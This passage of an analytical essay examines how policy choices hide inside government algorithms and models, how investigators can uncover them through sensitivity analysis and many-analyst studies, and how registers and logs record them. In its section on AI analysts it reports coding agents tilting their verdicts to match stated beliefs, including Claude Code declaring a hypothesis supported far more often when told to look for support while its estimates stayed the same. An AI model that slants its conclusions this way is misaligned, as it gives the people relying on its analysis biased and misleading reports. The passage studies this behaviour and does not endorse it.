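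Wagner's claim about motive is harder to establish than her claim about exaggeration. Officials may sincerely believe that the science settles the matter, especially if they trained as scientists, so her general argument cannot show that a particular agency concealed a choice. She later argued in *The "Bad Science" Fiction* that a popular remedy, reforms meant to ensure "good science" in regulation, missed the mark and could do significant damage. Better studies would help with bad data, but they would not reveal a value judgement that the agency had mixed in with its findings.

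### Policy bought from a supplier

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, begin with Eric Loomis, who challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing in Wisconsin. Judges there may not use gender as a factor in sentencing. The state said that the software compared each offender with a group of the same gender, but Wisconsin's highest court decided the case without anyone having established how gender affected the scores. In 2017 the federal government advised the US Supreme Court not to hear the case, partly because this was still unclear. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had deliberated about the software's use of gender, and conclude that the state had left the decision to the supplier.

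Purchasing rules make it easy for policy choices to stay hidden. The rules focus on competition, price and fairness between bidders, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Officials may think they are buying a tool to carry out an existing policy, and many could not evaluate the design even if the supplier showed it to them. In a study that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve.

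A design choice can also rest on an assumption about how people live. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture stopped several groceries that served Muslim East African families from accepting food stamps. Its software had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars as signs of fraud. But women in these families often shopped in groups because few had transport, ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound, and sometimes bought an entire goat to freeze. Mulligan and Bamberger regard using one model for every community as a policy choice. Part of the problem was a factual mistake that a visit to the shops could have corrected. It is still an open question how many honest shopkeepers from a small minority the department may wrongly suspect in order to catch more fraud overall.

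The procurement explanation fits COMPAS and the hospital software well, but it fits most of the six cases only partly. The Australian department built its own funding algorithm, and Lavingia worked for the government. Officials can question the designer when the work is done in-house, but they still need to know which questions to ask.

### When a design choice needs public comment

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to publish most proposed rules, invite comments and respond to them before the rules take effect, a process called notice and comment. The act exempts internal procedures, contracts, non-binding policy statements and interpretative rules, which explain existing law without adding to it. An agency can plausibly claim one of these exemptions for almost any software.

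Courts judge a rule by its practical effect, whatever the agency calls it. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the board had issued guidelines with a table that gave the months a prisoner would serve according to the severity of the offence and a score. The board called these guidelines general statements of policy. The court held that the public should have had a chance to comment, because calculating the score was "purely mechanical" and the result had a substantial effect on release. A modern risk score attached to a fixed protocol looks very similar to the board's table.

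In a 1987 case, the Food and Drug Administration described its numerical limits on contaminants in food as non-binding, but the court found that such precise figures bound the agency. A case nine years later concerned a regulation that required suitable fences around dangerous animals, which an agency had interpreted in an internal memo as a minimum of eight feet. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that nobody could derive eight feet from the regulation, so the agency had made a new rule. The same reasoning could apply to many thresholds in software. Citron adds a case in which an agency had followed its supposedly flexible policy in about 292 of 300 decisions, which persuaded the court that the policy was a rule.

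Agencies must also give reasons for their choices, even when they don't need public comment. In 1985 a court found that the Department of Energy had not adequately explained its use of a 10% discount rate to value savings from efficient appliances. Savings of $100 a year for 15 years are worth about $761 today at 10% and $1,194 at 3%. A standard that adds $1,000 to an appliance's price to achieve those savings therefore fails a cost-benefit test at 10% and passes at 3%. In 1990 judges sent back a decision on carbon monoxide monitors in mines because the agency had considered missed dangers but not false alarms.

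These rulings concerned written policies and analyses, and extending them to code is an argument by analogy. Florida lawyers made that argument in 2005 against an online benefits form that offered no option for relatives applying on a child's behalf. The state settled and agreed to fix the form, so no court ruled on the argument. The federal act does not govern states and counties, which have their own laws.

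### The Social Security software

*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) applies the argument to disability claims. According to the Congressional Research Service, to qualify for benefits, adults must be unable to do certain past jobs or any other substantial work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. Examiners at the first stage must use a program called eCAT, which takes them through the required steps and produces the official explanation of their decision.

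The Social Security Administration has a set of medical-vocational rules for the last step of a disability decision. Rule 204.00 covers people who can still do heavy work and generally treats them as not disabled. An examiner can either let such a rule "direct" (dictate) the decision or use it as a framework for weighing the evidence. Without changing the regulation, the agency used version 9.0 of its eCAT software to stop examiners from "inadvertently" using Rule 204.00 to direct a decision.

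Talbert argues that a court may never learn that eCAT disallows a line of reasoning, because judges review the explanation eCAT produces, which will omit that reasoning. He would require agencies to consider notice and comment when a system is mandatory in decisions about benefits or liberty, limits lawful lines of reasoning across all cases, and shapes the record that courts review.

The agency's best reply is that it only applied existing law. If the regulation never allowed examiners to treat Rule 204.00 as decisive in these cases, the software prevented a mistake and removed no lawful choice. The word "inadvertently" supports this reading. Preventing the mistake might also have helped applicants, because the rule usually leads to a refusal. But if some examiners could lawfully have treated the rule as decisive, banning this in every case went further than the regulation and looks more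 like a new rule. Talbert doesn't establish which is true, so his example shows how software could change the law in practice, but not that eCAT did.

Talbert's other example is stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations that its risk software could make about detained migrants. He cites an estimate that this change halved the number of releases. Officials could hardly call the change a correction if release remained a lawful outcome.

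An agency could also say that the software only organises the work. That defence works for a change in the order of screens, but calling a change procedural does not show that it is harmless. In *New Technologies, Old Rights*, Howe describes recent changes to benefits processing in American offices that had major consequences for claimants even though the eligibility rules stayed the same.

Written guidance can restrict reasoning too. The Social Security Administration's *Guidance Regarding the Citation of Certain Occupations at Step Five* tells staff to provide more evidence and explanation before relying on certain occupations to refuse a claim. A related message bars them from citing others, including agricultural engineer, according to NOSSCR's *Jobs from SSA EMs* (2024), a list from an association of claimants' representatives. Whether or not these messages needed public comment, a claimant's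 lawyer can read them and object when an examiner ignores them. The agency should publish its software's restrictions in the same form and cite the law it believes it is applying. It should then seek public comment when the software removes an option that the law left open.

### The case for leaving choices unstated

Some choices may do less harm if nobody spells them out. Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt made the best-known version of this argument in *Tragic Choices* (1978). When there are too few dialysis machines, any open rule for choosing patients will violate something people hold dear, such as the belief that no life is worth more than another. Societies sometimes soften the conflict by letting a body such as a jury decide without giving reasons. Calabresi and Bobbitt recognised that this sacrifices some honesty.

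A related defence holds that people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such results "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article. In the survey of discounting experts, for example, broad acceptance of a 2% rate did not depend on agreement about its components. A government that insisted on first settling what we owe to future generations might still have no discount rate.

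Openness can also make policy worse. Wang and colleagues note that interest groups sometimes get a favoured category, such as veterans, added to the rules for a benefit. A published list of weights would give every group a number to lobby over. Human judgement is not always open either, because a judge or caseworker can decide cases for years without stating a goal.

These are good arguments against demanding a complete moral theory, but they do little to justify hiding a choice in a model. People can reach the kind of agreement Sunstein describes only if they can see the outcome they are agreeing on. A government can publish a 2% rate, along with the results at 1% and 3%, while its economists still disagree about ethics. The jury comparison fails because a jury decides one case and the next jury may decide differently, whereas a formula applies the same unstated judgement to everybody until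 someone changes it. The harm that Calabresi and Bobbitt feared from openness is also uncertain, since for decades the EPA openly put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death.

### Authority and expertise

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that design decisions that set policy need both expert reasoning and political accountability. Legislators cannot vote on every feature of a risk score, so they have to delegate. Delegation is legitimate if the law allows it and the legislators know which policy choices they are handing over and can take them back.

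By this standard, the Senate chairman had clear authority over the baseline. Allegheny County was entitled to adopt a household score, and its elected leaders can change it. The Australian government could lawfully set funding levels, but Parliament had little chance to judge the formula because the Rules omitted its weights. Lavingia's position was the weakest, because it was unclear who had approved his rules for what counted as essential to veterans' care.

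The researchers who forecast AI policy can choose a formula for a study without any public authority. But if a legislature uses their ranking to plan its session, it needs to decide whether the formula reflects its own priorities, because its members are accountable for the bills they don't read.

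## How hidden choices are found

A legislature can't decide whether a formula reflects its priorities until somebody has found the choices in it. The number of choices an investigator can find depends largely on how much access the model's owner allows. The table starts with the method that needs the least access.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Published reports, notes and rules | Choices that somebody wrote down |
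| Comparing matched cases | A way to run the model on altered cases | How far one input changes a result |
| Recovering a cost ratio | The cut-off, and outcomes for cases near it | The weighting of missed cases against false alarms that would justify the cut-off |
| Removing features and retraining | The training data | Whether the model's accuracy depends on a disputed feature |
| Full sensitivity analysis | The whole model, and a range for every input | Which assumptions cause most of the variation in the result |

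### Reading the documents

A patient reader could have found Stern's 0.1%, the Senate's baseline and the planned fuel-duty rises, but documents seldom record every choice.

A published description of a method can leave out choices that appear only in the code. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI coding agents, language models that write and run their own programs, to reproduce 72 results from a 2014 article on immigration and support for social policy. Working only from a description of the methods, the agents exactly matched about 1% of the results or fewer, although they got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% and 78%. With the original code, they matched everything except one misprint. The code contained four choices about how to prepare the data, such as how to treat people who gave no answer about their income,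 that were in neither the article nor its supplement.

Checklists of common choices help, but they are incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) recovered 1,120 items from analyses by AI agents, and about a third did not fit its fixed list of categories, including one decision that changed the conclusion.

### Comparing matched cases

An investigator who can run the model can give it two cases that differ in only one input and compare the scores. The Allegheny auditors did this with records of behavioural-health treatment. For a policy question, the number of cases that cross a cut-off usually matters more than the average change in score.

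Testers need to run a language model several times on each input because the same input can produce different answers. If a model flags a contract in six runs out of ten, and in seven out of ten after somebody rewords one sentence, the difference could easily be chance. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions when given the same task and data. One cause was the way the software sorted tied records, which affected which record counted as the first.

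A matched comparison can also give false reassurance. Changing only a patient's race would not have changed the hospital software's score, even though the software put Black patients at a disadvantage by predicting spending. The test shows how a model treats an input, but not whether the model is predicting the right thing. Changing one input can also create an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience, for whom the model's output means little.

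### Working backwards from a cut-off

If an agency acts above a known probability, the threshold formula gives the relative weight it places on missed cases and false alarms. If it publishes only a ranking, the investigator also needs to know what happened to people near the cut-off. For example, if 10% of the people just above the cut-off turn out to be in danger, the agency is acting as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a false alarm.

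If the agency hires more staff and lowers the cut-off until the figure is 5%, the ratio rises to 19, although nobody there has changed their mind about the harm. The calculation also needs a record of danger that does not depend on the agency's decisions, which rules out using removals from home.

### Removing features and comparing models

An investigator who has the training data can retrain the model without a disputed feature and measure how much accuracy it loses. In Allegheny County, juvenile-probation records added almost no accuracy.

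Rebuilding the model without a feature tests that feature's importance better than blanking it out in the finished model, because the remaining features can compensate for its absence. But the result can still mislead when features overlap. If jail and probation records contain much the same information, removing only one may barely change the predictions, even though removing both could change them a lot. Investigators therefore need to remove related features together as well as separately.

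Equally accurate models can disagree about a large share of the people they score, a situation called model multiplicity. Suppose two models each classify 80 people out of 100 correctly as high or low risk. If they make their mistakes about different people, they disagree about 40 of the 100. Whoever chose between them relied on something other than accuracy, such as cost, habit, the order in which a program tried the options, or a view about who should benefit.

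Multiplicity means that several models are equally accurate, so accuracy did not require choosing any particular one. This does not show that anyone intended the chosen model's consequences, or that another model would have been better. Whether models are equally accurate also depends on the measure. Two models with the same overall accuracy may differ in accuracy among the highest-risk cases, and two that predict spending equally well may not predict illness equally well.

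Sometimes the simpler model is only slightly worse. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) uses German records to predict how long people will stay unemployed. It compares a complex model with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that fits on one sheet of paper. The tree found 1% to 8% fewer of the people at highest risk, depending on how many people an employment office could screen. An office might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for a model its caseworkers can explain.

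### Measuring the effect of every assumption

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one assumption and holds the rest fixed. Quiggin (2006) wrote in *Sensitivity analysis* that this kind of testing quickly identified the pure rate of time preference as the crucial parameter in the Stern Review.

Changing one assumption at a time misses effects that appear only when several change together. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) borrows a comparison with a scaffold made of several ladders, which nobody would test by shaking one ladder at a time. Changing assumptions singly also leaves most combinations untried. With ten assumptions, the combinations tested all lie inside a sphere that fills only about 0.25% of the box containing all possible combinations.

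A full analysis varies everything at once, usually over thousands of runs, and then divides the variance of the results among the inputs. The standard measure is the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. It is the share of the output's variance that one input causes on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the model's output and Xᵢ is one of its inputs. To calculate the index, an analyst holds Xᵢ at one value, lets all the other inputs vary, and takes the average of Y. The analyst repeats this for other values of Xᵢ, then divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of Y. If the inputs are independent and the index is 0.85, learning the true value of Xᵢ would remove 85% of Y's variance on average.

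The method can be applied by hand to climate damage 100 years from now. Let D be the damage and r the discount rate. With continuous discounting, the logarithm of the present value is

ln D − 100r.

Suppose ln D has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of the estimates of damage lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the middle one. Its variance is 0.5² = 0.25. Suppose also that r is equally likely to take any value from Stern's 1.4% to Nordhaus's 5.5%. Then 100r runs from 1.4 to 5.5, a width of 4.1, and the variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12:

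4.1² / 12 ≈ 1.40

S_r = 1.40 / (1.40 + 0.25) ≈ 0.85

The discount rate accounts for about 85% of the variance and the damage for the other 15%. On these assumptions, most of the disagreement would remain even if the damage were known perfectly.

The discount rate's 85% share depends on the ranges, which someone also has to choose. The share falls to 57% if r runs from 1% to 3%, to 25% if r runs from 1.5% to 2.5%, and to zero if the analyst fixes r at 2%. It also depends on the scale. If the analyst measures the result in dollars instead of logarithms, and ln D follows a normal distribution, the discount rate alone accounts for about 65% of the variance and the damage alone for 17%. The remaining 18% comes from their interaction, because a change in the damage matters more when the discount rate is low.

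A range can also be wrong. Saltelli and colleagues describe a safety model, made up of 286 sub-models, for the proposed nuclear-waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. The rock was later found to contain a form of chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests, which implied a rate of about three metres a year. No analysis within the original range could have revealed the error.

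### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli and colleagues propose sensitivity auditing, a wider review with seven rules, for models that inform policy. It covers the numbers as well as who framed the question, for what purpose, and what they left out.

| Rule | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Check for rhetorical use | Does the model clarify the question, or does it mainly lend authority to an answer somebody had already chosen? |
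| 2. Hunt for assumptions | What did the builders take for granted, including in figures they borrowed from other fields? |
| 3. Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Did anyone understate uncertainty to get a precise answer, or exaggerate it to avoid one? |
| 4. Find sensitive assumptions early | Did the builders find the assumptions that matter most before their critics did? |
| 5. Aim for transparency | Can an outsider reproduce the result and see how far it depends on particular choices? |
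| 6. Do the right sums | Does the model address the problem that matters to the people affected? |
| 7. Focus the analysis | Did the builders vary all the assumptions together and report the effect on the result that the policy depends on? |

Several of the earlier cases would fail at least one rule. The EPA applied a stricter standard of certainty to health benefits than to costs, which rule 3 should catch. Stern's team published its sensitivity analysis only after the main report, too late to satisfy rule 4. The hospital software made its calculations correctly, but it calculated the wrong thing for a programme meant to help the sickest patients.

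Saltelli and colleagues illustrate the search for assumptions with a Dutch study of overhead power lines. In 2000 the country's Health Council reported a fairly consistent association between living near the lines and childhood leukaemia. The government asked its public-health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110 nationwide.

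Another team later identified 35 assumptions behind that estimate. At a workshop, experts, including some from the institute, ranked them by their likely influence on the result and judged how well evidence supported each one. The most influential assumptions tended to have the weakest support, and the most troublesome were already in the risk figures that the institute took from epidemiological studies. The top-ranked assumption was that the lines cause leukaemia at all. The ministry had specified that condition in its request, so the institute was not wrong to adopt it, but people could easily repeat the estimate without mentioning the condition.

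The rules give an auditor good questions but no standard for passing, and two auditors could answer them differently. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) recommends the method but acknowledges that not every rule applies to every model. Saltelli and colleagues also acknowledge that opponents of regulation can use demands for transparency to delay it. They want people affected by a model to take part in the audit. These participants could raise assumptions that specialists overlook, but whoever chooses them gains influence over the findings.

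Rule 1 can also lead auditors to guess at motives. Saltelli and colleagues say that both the Stern Review team and its opponents appeared to use models to promote positions they already held. A commentary on *whether environmental modellers are wrong* objects to similar claims about scientists' political motives, because modellers may assess only part of the uncertainty for lack of time, computing power or statistical expertise. The objection is fair, since an auditor can show that a range was too narrow without knowing why somebody chose it. Modellers are also more likely to cooperate with an audit that doesn't accuse them of bad faith.

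### Seventy-three teams with the same data

All these methods start from one finished model. Another approach is to give the same data and question to many analysts and see where their results differ.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They used the same international survey, which covered up to 31 countries, and submitted their plans before running their models. The organisers promised co-authorship to every researcher who finished, whatever they found, to remove the usual incentive to produce a striking result.

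Just over half of the 1,253 estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. About a quarter showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some treated two measures of immigration as separate tests. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

The organisers then tried to explain the differences using 107 decisions that at least three teams had made. These explained only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. Expertise and prior beliefs explained little more, which left 95.2% unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that researchers make many decisions so small that "they often do not even register as decisions". Even a candid author would leave these out of a list of assumptions, so a careful reader would not find them there.

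Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thought this too gloomy. The survey asked about six different policies, from pensions to housing, so the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. Much of the variation was between estimates from the same team, and most estimates were close to zero, as in the earlier study that inspired the project. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that precise hypotheses matter, but said they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers receive a broad hypothesis and data that seem suitable for it. Government analysts often receive equally broad questions. Engzell's criticism therefore weakens the experiment as evidence that researchers are unreliable, but supports the advice to define a target variable before starting work.

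Researchers still disagree about whether political views affected the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reexamined the data and reported an effect. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research*, replied that the finding depended on a coding error that had excluded 80 data points from four teams, and that correcting it made the effect statistically insignificant. Borjas and Breznau have published a response.

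### Repetitions with AI analysts

Few agencies could recruit 73 teams, but AI agents can now repeat an analysis hundreds of times at little cost. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. For the hypothesis about trading volume, the choice of whether to measure it in dollars or shares accounted for 95% of the variance in the results. When one choice dominates like this, an investigator knows exactly what to ask the people responsible. For another hypothesis, the most important choice accounted for only 14%.

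The agents also considered a narrower range of methods than human researchers had in a similar experiment. Written reviews by other agents barely reduced their disagreement. Their results moved much closer together after they received the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agreement among AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that no hidden choice remains.

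Instructions can affect the results too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI agents to run nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets. Agents told that the hypothesis was implausible supported it 34 to 66 percentage points less often, depending on the dataset, than agents encouraged to search for supporting results. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

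Two other experiments used the immigration question and reached conflicting results about stated beliefs.

| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 20 runs by each of two agents | 20 runs for each of two opposing beliefs |
| What each run reported | All its estimates and a verdict | One estimate, chosen from 100 |
| Effect of a stated belief | Different methods, but similar estimates and verdicts | Estimates moved towards the belief |

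In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was almost zero in the first of ten rounds and then grew. It widened again when each agent chose which estimate to report. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields judged 40 analyses from across the study's four questions, and a majority of reviewers found no major error in 31.

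The freedom to choose one estimate from 100 may explain part of the conflict, but it can't explain all of it, because the verdicts in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues did not change either, and the two teams used different AI models. Miao and colleagues report that the agents' gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers, but Auspurg and Brüderl dispute that human gap.

When Alizadeh and colleagues told one agent, Claude Code, to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed almost the same, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. An investigator who checked only the estimates would have missed this. The rule for turning estimates into a conclusion therefore needs to be checked separately, as does the rule for deciding which risk scores lead to a visit.

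AI analysts can also help investigators examine published work. Gao and Xiao's agents listed the defensible choices in ten published studies and tested the combinations for tens of dollars per study. Some conclusions held under every valid combination and others held under none. The articles did not discuss most of the choices that were most likely to overturn their conclusions.

Such tests are promising, but they also contain hidden choices, because one agent decides which alternatives count as valid. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a similar project, ran its analysis of each paper only once, so it does not show how much the results would differ in a second run. Most of the papers and some published criticism of them were probably also in the models' training data. When a public agency uses such a test, people who know the programme should at least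 review the list of alternatives.

### Options outside the model

Every method described so far can miss an option that nobody included in the model. For example, an investigator could test every feature of a model that ranks people for help without asking whether the government should pay to help more people.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare these two options. In their German data, about 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. When an office used the model to screen 10% of newly unemployed people, it reached 28% of those who would be out of work that long. Screening 25% with the same model reached 56% of them.

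The researchers summarise the comparison in a prediction-access ratio:

PAR = extra people found by expanding capacity / extra people found by improving prediction

If hiring caseworkers would find 300 more people at risk and improving the model would find 100 more, the ratio is 3. Hiring is the better use of money unless it costs more than three times as much as improving the model. The researchers found that when capacity was limited and the model already had some predictive power, expanding capacity usually did more than an equal step in prediction. But they counted screening one more percentage point of the population as equal to explaining one more percentage point of variation, and these may cost very different amounts. An agency therefore has to use its own costs to compare them.

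The calculation also treats screening people who do not need help as harmless. That is reasonable for an offer of job training but not for a child-welfare investigation, which can frighten a family even if it finds nothing. In Allegheny County, investigating more families would find more children in danger but also disturb more families without cause, so the ratio would leave out an important harm.

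When places are scarce, the same ranking can produce a much wider gap between groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses a simplified model that serves everyone in the highest category before anyone in the next. Suppose each of two categories contains 100 people. With 150 places, everyone in the first category and half of the second receive help, so the first group's chances are twice as good. With 105 places, they are 20 times as good. The ranking is just as accurate in both cases, and an audit of its features would not reveal the difference.

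The hospital experiment kept the number of places fixed, but an investigator can include the budget in a sensitivity analysis by varying that number too. Other missing options are harder to add because nobody has data on them. For example, an older applicant may know that a ramp would help her more than weekly cleaning. Agencies can learn about such options by asking people before commissioning a model, while they can still change its purpose.

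## How the choices can be recorded and published

A choice that an investigator has found can disappear from view again when staff leave or a supplier updates the software. An assumption log guards against this by keeping a dated record of each assumption in a model, with its reason, owner and effect on the result. For a policy choice, the log should also list the rejected options, because a reader who sees only the chosen one may not realise there were others.

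### What a record needs

A useful record includes the choice in plain words, the alternatives rejected, the reason, the effect on results, the person with authority over the choice, and a date or event that will prompt a review. The description of the effect should cover who gains and who loses, as well as any change in accuracy. The person with authority is often not the person who wrote the code. A fall in interest rates could prompt a review of a discount rate, and a new law could prompt a review of a budget baseline.

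The table shows a filled-in record for Allegheny County's rule that one high-scoring child can make a whole household "high risk". The last column lists what seems to be missing from the county's reports and the outside studies of the tool.

| Item | What is public | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Staff investigate by default if any child scores 18 to 20 and at least one is under 16 | Nothing important |
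| Alternatives | Auditors listed several, including showing every child's score or only that of the child in the report | Whether the county compared them before it adopted the rule |
| Reason | Staff have to assess every child on a report anyway | Why screeners should not see each child's score |
| Effect | The protocol labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of others high risk | The same figures under each alternative, and how many endangered children each would miss |
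| Authority | The county's human services department runs the tool | Which official approved this rule |
| Reopening | The county has changed its cut-offs and age limits several times | A review date, or a result that would trigger a review |

The most important omission is the effect of the household rule, which the 33% and 20% figures do not show because they come from the whole protocol. The county could measure this effect by applying the alternatives to last year's reports, although counting the endangered children would require a measure of danger other than removal from home.

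Short descriptions of the tool can easily hide its rule for scoring a report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes "a single risk score" for the children on a report, which could equally mean an average. Screeners made a collaborative "game" of working out how the tool behaved, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

### Five existing instruments

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which replaced a 2015 edition, gives British government analysts guidance on two kinds of such logs. An assumptions log and a decisions log should both give the date, the reason, the person responsible and the person who signed it off, but only the assumptions log should also quantify the effect. If analysts recorded the household rule in a decisions log, they wouldn't have to measure its effect. Analysts should also document the methods they considered,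 and they can set a "sunset date" after which nobody should use the model. Departments should list their business-critical models every year, but they don't have to publish the logs.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires British departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The template includes a field called "alternatives considered". An earlier version of the guidance, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), gives a sample entry for an invented council that allocates school places. The council's model prioritises preferred schools, then less total travel time, then keeping siblings together. Putting preferences ahead of travel is a policy choice, because one child's preferred place may give other children a longer journey. The sample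 entry records that the council considered other sets of admissions criteria, but it does not list them or explain why the council rejected them. A department could therefore follow this example without making its main policy choice explicit.

The ATRS also covers few of the forecasts and valuations that guide general policy. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) excludes most models covered by the AQuA Book because they do not drive decisions about particular people. A British model that priced carbon would therefore need an internal log but probably no public record.

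Canada's federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The form records the department's reasons for automation and the name of the senior official responsible for the programme. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement.

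This scoring also contains policy choices. A system with 90 of the 169 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If it also earns 60 of the 75 points for mitigation, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score, which falls to 45%, or Level II. With 59 points it would stay at Level III. Departments that do not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score, so a system can look safer because its department knows less about it. Somebody worried about missed risks would have chosen the highest score as the default.

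Model cards, which come from industry research, are short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended use, its data and its accuracy for different groups. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in 2019. Their template includes decision thresholds and the reasons for them, which is more than many public agencies record. But a developer usually writes the card before knowing who will use the model, so it cannot include a particular county's reasons for setting its investigation threshold at 18.

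Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of policy choices. Among other things, it requires developers of high-risk systems to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system is designed to optimise for, and certain trade-offs. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, but not budget forecasts. Regulators can request the documentation, but it is not public, so a parent or care applicant could not read it.

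| Instrument | Alternatives | Reason | Effect | Authority | Reopening | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA Book logs | Methods considered | Yes | For assumptions | Who decided and who signed off | Optional end date | Optional |
| ATRS | For the tool as a whole | For the tool as a whole | Performance and risks | Role of the senior official | Updates when the tool changes or retires | Yes |
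| Canadian assessment | Not for each design choice | For automating | Likely impact on people | Named senior official | On a schedule and after changes | Yes |
| Model card | No | For thresholds and measures | Accuracy by group | Developer's contact details | Version and date | Usually |
| EU Annex IV | Some trade-offs | Yes | Accuracy and foreseeable risks | Signatures on test reports only | Updates when the system changes | No |

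Their legal force varies just as much.

| Instrument | Force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA Book logs | Guidance, on a "comply or explain" basis | The 2025 edition applies |
| ATRS | Government policy without a statute behind it | Mandatory for central government since February 2024, introduced in phases |
| Canadian assessment | Binding on federal departments under a Treasury Board directive | In force, with amendments from June 2025 |
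| Model card | None of its own | Voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it |
| EU Annex IV | Law | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The European duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the new dates, the European rules, which contain the best questions about design choices, do not bind high-risk systems.

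### Compliance and its effects

British government departments were slow at first to publish records of their algorithmic tools. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, put the total at 125 by April 2026. Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool they had identified by March of that year. Because departments identified the tools themselves, outsiders cannot easily tell what they missed. The target also excluded the agencies and other public bodies that departments sponsor.

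In Canada, departments had published only 18 impact assessments by about mid-2024, five years after the directive, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The article does not say how many systems needed an assessment, so the compliance rate can't be calculated from this figure. Scassa also wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments were meant to be on the government's open-data portal "and some are".

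Canada's wider AI register, launched in November 2025, lists 409 systems. In the government's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, officials had promised details of how each model was trained, how its success was measured and how staff looked for bias. They published a first version from information they already had. Its fields include each system's purpose, supplier, data sources and expected results. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry and found that about 24% did not specify whether the system used personal information or where its data came from, and that few described how staff learned to interpret the output.

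One entry describes software that verifies identity documents for people who need a social insurance number. It works automatically "when certain criteria are met", but the entry does not list the criteria. Any policy choice would be in those criteria, because they determine who gets a number quickly and who waits for an official. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries, not the systems, so a department may have good internal records that it did not publish. The Government of Canada consulted the public on improvements between January and March 2026 and plans to report the responses in the autumn.

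Australia requires federal agencies to publish statements about their use of AI. A year after the requirement began, researchers found that many statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

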